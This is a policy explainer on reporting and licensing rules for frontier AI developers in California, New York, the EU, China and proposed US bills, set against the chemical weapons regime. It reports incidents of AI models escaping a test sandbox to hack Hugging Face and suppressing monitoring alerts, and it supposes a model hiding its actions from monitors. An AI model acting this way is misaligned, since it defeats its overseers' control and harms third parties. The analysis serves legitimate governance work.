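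The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, set up a large part of what the committee had thought impossible. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, which avoids the need to list every dangerous substance. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, traces this idea of banning a purpose to the League's own experts. The treaty's lists, called schedules, determine only who must report and how closely inspectors look. Schedule 1 consists mainly of weapons such as mustard gas and sarin. Thiodiglycol, the ingredient that had troubled the committee, is on Schedule 2, and a plant that makes more than a tonne of it in a year must declare it. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. Ordinary plants must also declare themselves if they make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains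 phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Tarnside would be exempt because the treaty leaves out plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

A private firm reports to its own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. British officials contact about 350 organisations a year to collect it, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The law requires those firms to admit OPCW inspectors, and anyone who wants to make, possess or use the most toxic chemicals needs a licence, much as the experts had suggested in 1932.

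The public learns little from these returns. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists which governments filed and when, but names no factories and gives no quantities. Ninety countries declared relevant activities for 2024, 21 of them late, and Kuwait's figures arrived almost a year after the deadline. Only 66 had filed for 2025 by the next deadline. An OPCW official said in *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) that strict confidentiality is essential because the checks are so intrusive.

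When the experts of 1932 were asked about inspecting factories and publishing the results, commercial secrecy was one of their main objections. The industry probably accepted inspections because the results stayed confidential, which left firms with much less to lose. Sweden had made a similar deal with its arms firms in 1935.

But the committee was right about the effort involved. Roughly 5,000 plant sites are open to inspection. The OPCW used to carry out 241 industry inspections a year, but it cut the number during the pandemic and planned 200 for 2025. After pressure from governments including India (2025), its members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW (2025) budget decision. At 210 a year, the average site would be inspected about once every 24 years. Sites with the riskiest chemicals get more attention, but for most firms the declaration is the main safeguard.

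Confidential checks are also less effective when a government lies. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 but left part of its weapons programme out of its declarations, and the OPCW is still paying for a special mission there. The League's drug controllers had faced the same problem with Japan's state heroin factory. Publishing the output of every Syrian chemical plant would have helped little, since the figures would also have omitted the undeclared weapons.

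### When to publish

Publishing reports is most likely to make firms safer when readers can compare the firms. Inventory entries use the same units and cover the same year, so a reporter can easily rank a county's plants. The arms reports of the 1930s listed what firms had permission to ship, not what they had shipped. AI developers write their safety frameworks largely in their own terms, so it is hard to tell whose precautions are stricter.

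To act on a report, readers also need some power over the firm or their own safety. Investors can sell their shares, councils can refuse permission for a new building and residents can learn when to close their windows. Publishing a figure that only a chemist can interpret will do little unless a newspaper or campaign group employs a chemist to explain it.

Someone must also be able to catch false reports. Air monitors made this possible for part of the American inventory, and European inspectors visit the sites whose details are public. Without such a check, a firm that measures its leaks honestly looks worse than one that uses an estimating method that gives low figures.

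Publishing reports does harm when attackers gain the most from them, or when firms stop recording what went wrong because they expect hostile readers. Regulators can often avoid both problems by making part of a report public and reserving the rest for officials, as under the British explosives rules and the American risk plans.

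## What must frontier AI developers report today?

Developers of the most capable AI models must publish an account of their safety precautions, describe each new model when they release it, and tell officials about certain serious accidents. California and the European Union already impose these duties, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. None of the three requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. China's rules are closer to a licensing system, though they cover services offered to the public and not training.

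### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act covers a developer as soon as it begins training a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

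A large developer must publish a safety framework, a written account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident where a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

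Under SB 53, each company chooses its own danger levels and safeguards, but the state can seek a penalty if the company does not follow them. The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The company removed a commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards, because competitors had made no equivalent promise. SB 53 would not stop a company from weakening its legally required framework in the same way. The company would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody would have to approve the change.

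Every frontier developer must also publish what the Act calls a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer only has to give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If it used no outside evaluators, it can meet that last requirement by saying so.

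A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must keep these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. Internal use can be risky. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

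Developers may remove information from their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The Act does not require them to send that version to the state. It sets no minimum that a firm must disclose despite these concerns, unlike the rules for the Toxics Release Inventory.

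The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an accident appears to face no penalty under the Act.

### The hack that California's law missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models escaped, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. California later said that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

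The Act's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the Hugging Face hack was far too small to qualify. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, that counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

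California gives AI developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Explosives inspectors and reactor regulators could learn from near misses, but the state requires AI developers to report very few of theirs.

This undermines the purpose of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as producing evidence for later policy. The paper explains that officials may entrench bad rules if they act too soon and leave the public exposed if they wait. It concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies, but it may have little to put in the first report.

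Employees can raise concerns even when no incident has occurred. The Act protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the Act. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the complaints every quarter with its directors, except any director accused in a complaint.

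OpenAI now wants the law to go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers should have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security. A duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to tell the state what they find. Governor Gavin Newsom addressed reporting more directly in September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend it to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he also asked how the state could require independent checks of safety frameworks.

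### Enforcement so far

SB 53 requires large AI developers to comply with their own frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of a possible breach of the Act. The group says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

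California's main case against OpenAI relies on laws older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he calls risky, which could cost the company far more than SB 53's penalties.

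The court has not ruled on these claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack. Bonta counts the hack as one of 80 known incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says it still does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions".

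The state had to use a subpoena and a lawsuit to find out who is right. SB 53 does not let officials enter an AI laboratory or examine its test logs, whereas ATF officers can examine Tarnside's records.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the amended text on the New York State Senate website. The law firm Alston & Bird gives 19 March 2026, which was correct before the Act was amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025, and it was to take effect 90 days later. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced most of the Act and moved the date to 2027, as another law firm explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original version seems to have been formally in force for about a week in March 2026.

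New York's amendment to the RAISE Act copied California's thresholds and most of its wording. The two states require almost identical frameworks and model reports, though the law firm Morrison Foerster calls them identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so a vague description is riskier in New York.

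New York also requires developers to report accidents sooner. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. But New York uses California's narrow definition of such incidents, so the Hugging Face hack probably would not have had to be reported there either. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

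The main addition is a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the developer's names and addresses, its contacts and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed and charges them for the cost of running the system.

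The office cannot reject a developer for being unsafe, so this is not a licence. It resembles the register of American arms makers in the 1930s, and a company is fined $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The office can make rules that require more reporting or publication without a new Act in New York.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a Washington think tank.

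### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed this threshold or will cross it. The Commission keeps a public list of these models.

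The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies. It must also publish a summary of the data it used for training. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. Most of the big American developers signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires a company to give the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of adopting it, and a model report by the time it releases the model. The company must publish summaries of these documents only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Sofi counts the EU among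 the places that make developers publish their frameworks, but most of the detail goes to officials in confidence.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The code's category for cybersecurity breaches does not require that anyone was hurt, so the code may cover incidents like the Hugging Face hack that California's definition leaves out.

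The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It gained these powers only in August 2026, so they have had little time to influence developers.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of computing power or revenue. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China through a provincial office. The Measures do not cover companies that develop models without offering them to the public.

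For the assessment, a national technical standard requires the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The company must show that at least 90% of the sampled answers are acceptable and that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Most of the 31 kinds concern what the model might say, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Much less of the assessment concerns whether a model could escape a test environment.

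The regulator publishes the names of services that complete the process, but not their assessments. It had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. A company generally cannot launch a service until the authorities accept its filing, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Although the official term is "filing", this amounts to a licence for each product. League of Nations officials warned in 1933 that the requirements in narcotics treaties mattered more than the word used for them.

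### What one developer files

Wexcombe is an invented company with headquarters in San Francisco and some engineers in New York. It had revenue of $600 million in 2026. In February 2027 it starts training a model that will use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and it plans to release the model in America and Europe on 1 September. It has signed the EU code.

| When | What Wexcombe provides | Who receives it |
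|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of learning how large the model will be | Notice that it will pass 10²⁵ operations | European Commission |
| Before its New York engineers start work on the model | Disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs | New York's new office, which lists the company publicly |
| Once training begins | Safety framework | The public |
| Within five business days of adopting the framework | Full, unredacted framework | EU AI Office |
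| Every three months | Summary of assessed risks from its own use of the model | California and New York officials, in confidence |
| By 1 September | Model report, and a summary of the training data for the EU | The public |
| By 1 September | Fuller model report | EU AI Office |

The same framework and model report can satisfy both states. If Wexcombe never offers the model to the public in China, it files nothing there.

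Suppose Wexcombe's engineers realise at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 October 2027 that the model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitors during ordinary use, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Wexcombe must report this to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 19 October. If the model instead breaks into another company's servers during a test and nobody is hurt, Wexcombe probably doesn't have to report it to either state.

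If Wexcombe had revenue of only $480 million, it would not need a published framework, quarterly summaries or a New York disclosure statement. Its American model report would have to include only a few basic facts. It would still have to report critical incidents, but neither state's law sets a penalty for a smaller developer that fails to do so. Its EU duties would stay much the same, because they depend on the model.

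With annual revenue of $600 million, Wexcombe could pay at most about $1 million, or 0.17% of its revenue, for one violation in California. In the EU, it could pay up to about $18 million, or €15 million if that were higher.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen to rely on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. They agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have outsiders assess those controls, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

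The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Reuters and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, report these deadlines:

- by 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor, and announces its plan for technical controls
- by 31 January 2027, each has minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting on its compliance

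Stan notes that the audits have no end date. The accord's published commitments also don't require a company to send the results to the government or publish them. California's law might apply to an outright lie about the audits, because it forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. They may not have interests that could impair their judgment, or evaluate their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation, which holds a state credential. Newsom's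 September order brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce its legal liability. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing profession time to grow. The enacted version only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. The six signatories of the accord have promised to hire auditors before California's register is due to open, and they can choose auditors who would not qualify for it.

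### Who tests the models

No federal law requires a developer to show a model to the government before releasing it. On 4 December 2026, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* still listed independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports among the proposals before Congress. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, has tested unreleased models, but only under voluntary agreements. These began with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute.

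The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, also tests models that developers agree to share. Like its American counterpart, it cannot demand a model or block a release. Both can warn a company about a dangerous ability while there is still time to fix it, which California's officials cannot do if they first see the results on release day. But a company can decline the test if it expects a bad result, or release the model despite one, whereas the War Office's chemists could prevent the army from buying an inventor's powder.

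The EU has a formal scientific panel of independent experts that helps the AI Office evaluate models. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model itself. The panel may raise an alert on its own initiative, whereas the American reactor committee lost its power to start reviews in 2025. The panel's advice does not bind the Commission, and the panel cannot delay a release.

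### How complete the published documents are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The criteria came from risk management in other dangerous industries, and included whether a company identifies its risks systematically and says how much risk it will accept. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified when it would pause development.

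The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, and companies wrote these frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The 52% figure is harder to excuse, because it compares companies with what at least one competitor already does. SB 53 alone probably won't close the gap, since a framework can cover all ten required subjects without giving any numbers.

Model reports also leave gaps. Sofi writes that AI companies publish evaluations of whether a model could help someone cause a pandemic, but typically not of whether it could help with a chemical attack, even though Anthropic has advertised for a chemical weapons specialist and OpenAI reportedly has too. A company may have good reason to keep the details of such a test from the public, but it has less reason to keep them from an official with a security clearance. Neither California nor New York requires companies to share these details with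 such officials.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the criteria also changed, so companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that other companies could disclose much more than they do.

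Companies were especially secretive about their training data and the computing power they used. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has crossed California's threshold if they don't know how many operations went into its model. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and to favour definitions that people outside the company can verify.

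## What would a licence for frontier AI developers require?

Wexcombe can release its model in America without anyone's approval, as long as it files the right documents. Several members of Congress want to change that. Their proposals differ mainly in whether the company, each model, or the auditors who check them would need approval.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who led the subcommittee, published their own licensing framework that September. Two years later they introduced a bill centred on compulsory testing. The Department of Energy would have evaluated models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers such as loss of control, according to Biometric Update's *Bill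 before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By then the federal government feared that regulation would slow AI development and was opposing states' attempts to regulate AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

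### The proposals

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. Also in October, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a plan for federal charters. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November. On 2 December, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

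| Proposal | What needs permission | Who tests | Who could stop a model, and when | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of each advanced model | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval | Approval applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No prior approval, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests come before internal use too |
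| FRONTIER Act, July text | Auditing the largest developers | Licensed auditors, whom the developer hires | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Audits and emergency orders cover it |
| American AI Security Act | Release, in most cases | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, through recommendations the developer must generally adopt | Review comes before release |
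| Anthropic's draft | Nothing, though evaluators register | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | The government, if it shows a foreseeable and imminent risk | The blocking power covers use as well as release |
| Jayapal's charter | The company, and release of high-risk systems | Government testing facilities | Federal officials, by refusing approval | Mainly through conditions on the company |

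This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed must start again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump could veto a bill, and the Associated Press reports that he encourages "self-policing" by the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need to win over about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah, and the MONITOR Act has none.

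### Licensing the auditor

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, a developer needs no licence, but the largest ones must hire an auditor who has one. The bill sorts companies by size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a model report and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents.
- A company that has also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years must register each year, publish a safety framework, and hire an outside firm annually to check that it follows the framework.
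- A company that has earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in that time must also hire an independent verification organisation for continuous assessment.

The annual check covers whether a company keeps its own promises. The independent verification organisation must judge whether those promises are good enough, which under the bill means they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This standard leaves much to the auditor's judgment, since two honest auditors could agree on the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon and still disagree about whether its benefits to medicine justify the risk.

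The auditor would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not soften a draft first. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the auditor would have another week to say whether the fixes were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If officials thought it had removed too much, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the redactions. Officials could also demand the full report, a power that California's law does not provide.

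To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. Officials would have to revoke a licence if a model the auditor had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the fault and the company had ignored its advice.

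Suppose Wexcombe has spent $2 billion on AI over three years. It would have to register and hire a firm for the annual check. Its revenue would be too small to require continuous assessment by a licensed auditor, even though its model is three times over the computing threshold. It would also have to report more incidents than it does today, because the bill counts any loss of control over a model as an incident, even if no one is hurt. If Wexcombe's model broke into another company's servers during a test, Wexcombe would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

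The July text would have barred states from setting their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements for developers. Trahan's office said it would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. On 19 November Trahan published the outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not joined the revised bill.

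### Licensing the model

The MONITOR Act comes closest to Tarnside's site licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer must get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think the Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, although that practice is officially voluntary.

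Requiring approval only at release would not cover internal use, and a company can use a model for months before selling it. The Hugging Face hack involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The SAFE draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

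The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into a new model, and to maintain a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could therefore ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without people. No licence in the older trades worked quite like this. For example, narcotics treaties limited how much morphine a country could make, but not how quickly a chemist could improve the process.

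Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give the review to the NSA, the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency. Developers would hand over the model, their safety tests and their release plans, and the NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to adopt its recommendations before release, but could release the model without them if the government missed the deadline.

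### Licensing the company

Jayapal's plan is a framework, not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would approve charters for smaller companies. A charter would last ten years. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and each company's board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

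Most of the conditions go beyond safety. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and it could not run a search engine or a social network. Amazon rents out computing power and makes its own models, but the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how Amazon would have to divide itself.

The weakest part of the plan is that Congress approves each large company. HSE must grant Tarnside's licence unless the site is unsuitable or the firm unfit, and it must give reasons for refusing. A majority in Congress would not have to give any, so a company could lose its charter for offending enough members, despite a perfect safety record, or keep one it did not deserve because it had many supporters there.

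### What would justify stopping a model?

The July FRONTIER text sets out the procedure for stopping a model. Suppose the Commerce Secretary decides on 1 March that Wexcombe's model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of harm on the scale California's law treats as catastrophic. The Secretary can serve a provisional order that takes effect at once, without warning Wexcombe first if there is no time to do so. Wexcombe has ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses by 15 April.

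Commerce can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary makes a new finding. Wexcombe can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. To prevent Wexcombe from evading the order by copying the model, it would also cover any new model that Wexcombe trained largely on the suspended model's output. Violating the order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

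The imminence test is hard to meet. The Hugging Face hack did far too little harm to count as a catastrophe, so Commerce could have acted only by showing that the same models were about to do something much worse. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it even harder for the government to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The Next Web reported in October that the government would have to persuade a court before acting, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it act first and defend its decision afterwards. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak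 AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies that the company had advocated since June, though The Next Web reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause overriding state laws.

Dario Amodei has since asked for more. On 30 November, he outlined possible legislation that would place outside testers inside AI companies and let the government block models it judged unsafe. He also wants companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a better one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei offered these as minimum requirements and opposed broadly overriding state laws.

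A different bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems that cost over $100 million to train and had earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack. The bill would not have covered that hack, because its definition of an incident excludes structured testing and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

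Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders think no approval process would be enough and want to ban "superintelligence" permanently. Their definition includes systems that match human cognitive performance as well as those that exceed it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei replies that a ban is neither feasible nor desirable and that careful companies can build AI safely. If they cannot, a licence would give official approval to something nobody should build.

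### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length but said nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Trump has suggested nearly the opposite, that strong regulation would drive the leading companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

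The size limits partly address this objection. A company like Argil could grow a great deal before the FRONTIER Act imposed any duties on it, while companies that had spent at least $10 billion would face the heaviest duties and bear costs that smaller rivals avoided. The objection is stronger against Jayapal's charter, which has no lower limit, and against any rule that makes it expensive to join the top group. Investors might hesitate to fund a challenger if it had to seek approval for its first large model while established firms already knew the examiners.

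Companies can also capture regulation by weakening the rules, and Anthropic's draft shows that this danger is real. Anthropic says AI could be catastrophic, yet its bill let the government act only at the last minute. In 1902 Parke-Davis asked for strict vaccine rules, which helped it against smaller makers but also made vaccines cleaner. Congress should be more suspicious of a company that asks for regulation and then supplies a lenient text than of one that asks for strict rules.

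### Who should pay the auditors?

Under several of these plans, developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Anthropic's draft allows this as long as payment does not depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act has the same condition for its annual check. The condition would stop an obvious bribe, but a company could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, told Capitol Releases that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes would keep up with AI better than fixed rules. But this market would have about five large customers. An auditor that lost one of them over an unwelcome report might lose a fifth of its income, and its competitors would see that such reports can lose them customers. The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over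 a catastrophe unless someone proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing a licence would then have to provide most of the deterrence that lawsuits provide in other professions.

As safeguards, the bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check an auditor's findings, and would require the GAO to report each year on whether auditors were independent. Congress could go further by having the government assign auditors to companies and pay the auditors from a fee charged to every developer. That would keep private expertise and remove most of the auditors' incentive to please the companies they audit.

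Government evaluators, as in the SAFE draft, would not need the client's approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry, because there are so few companies to cover. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

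### Does the government know enough?

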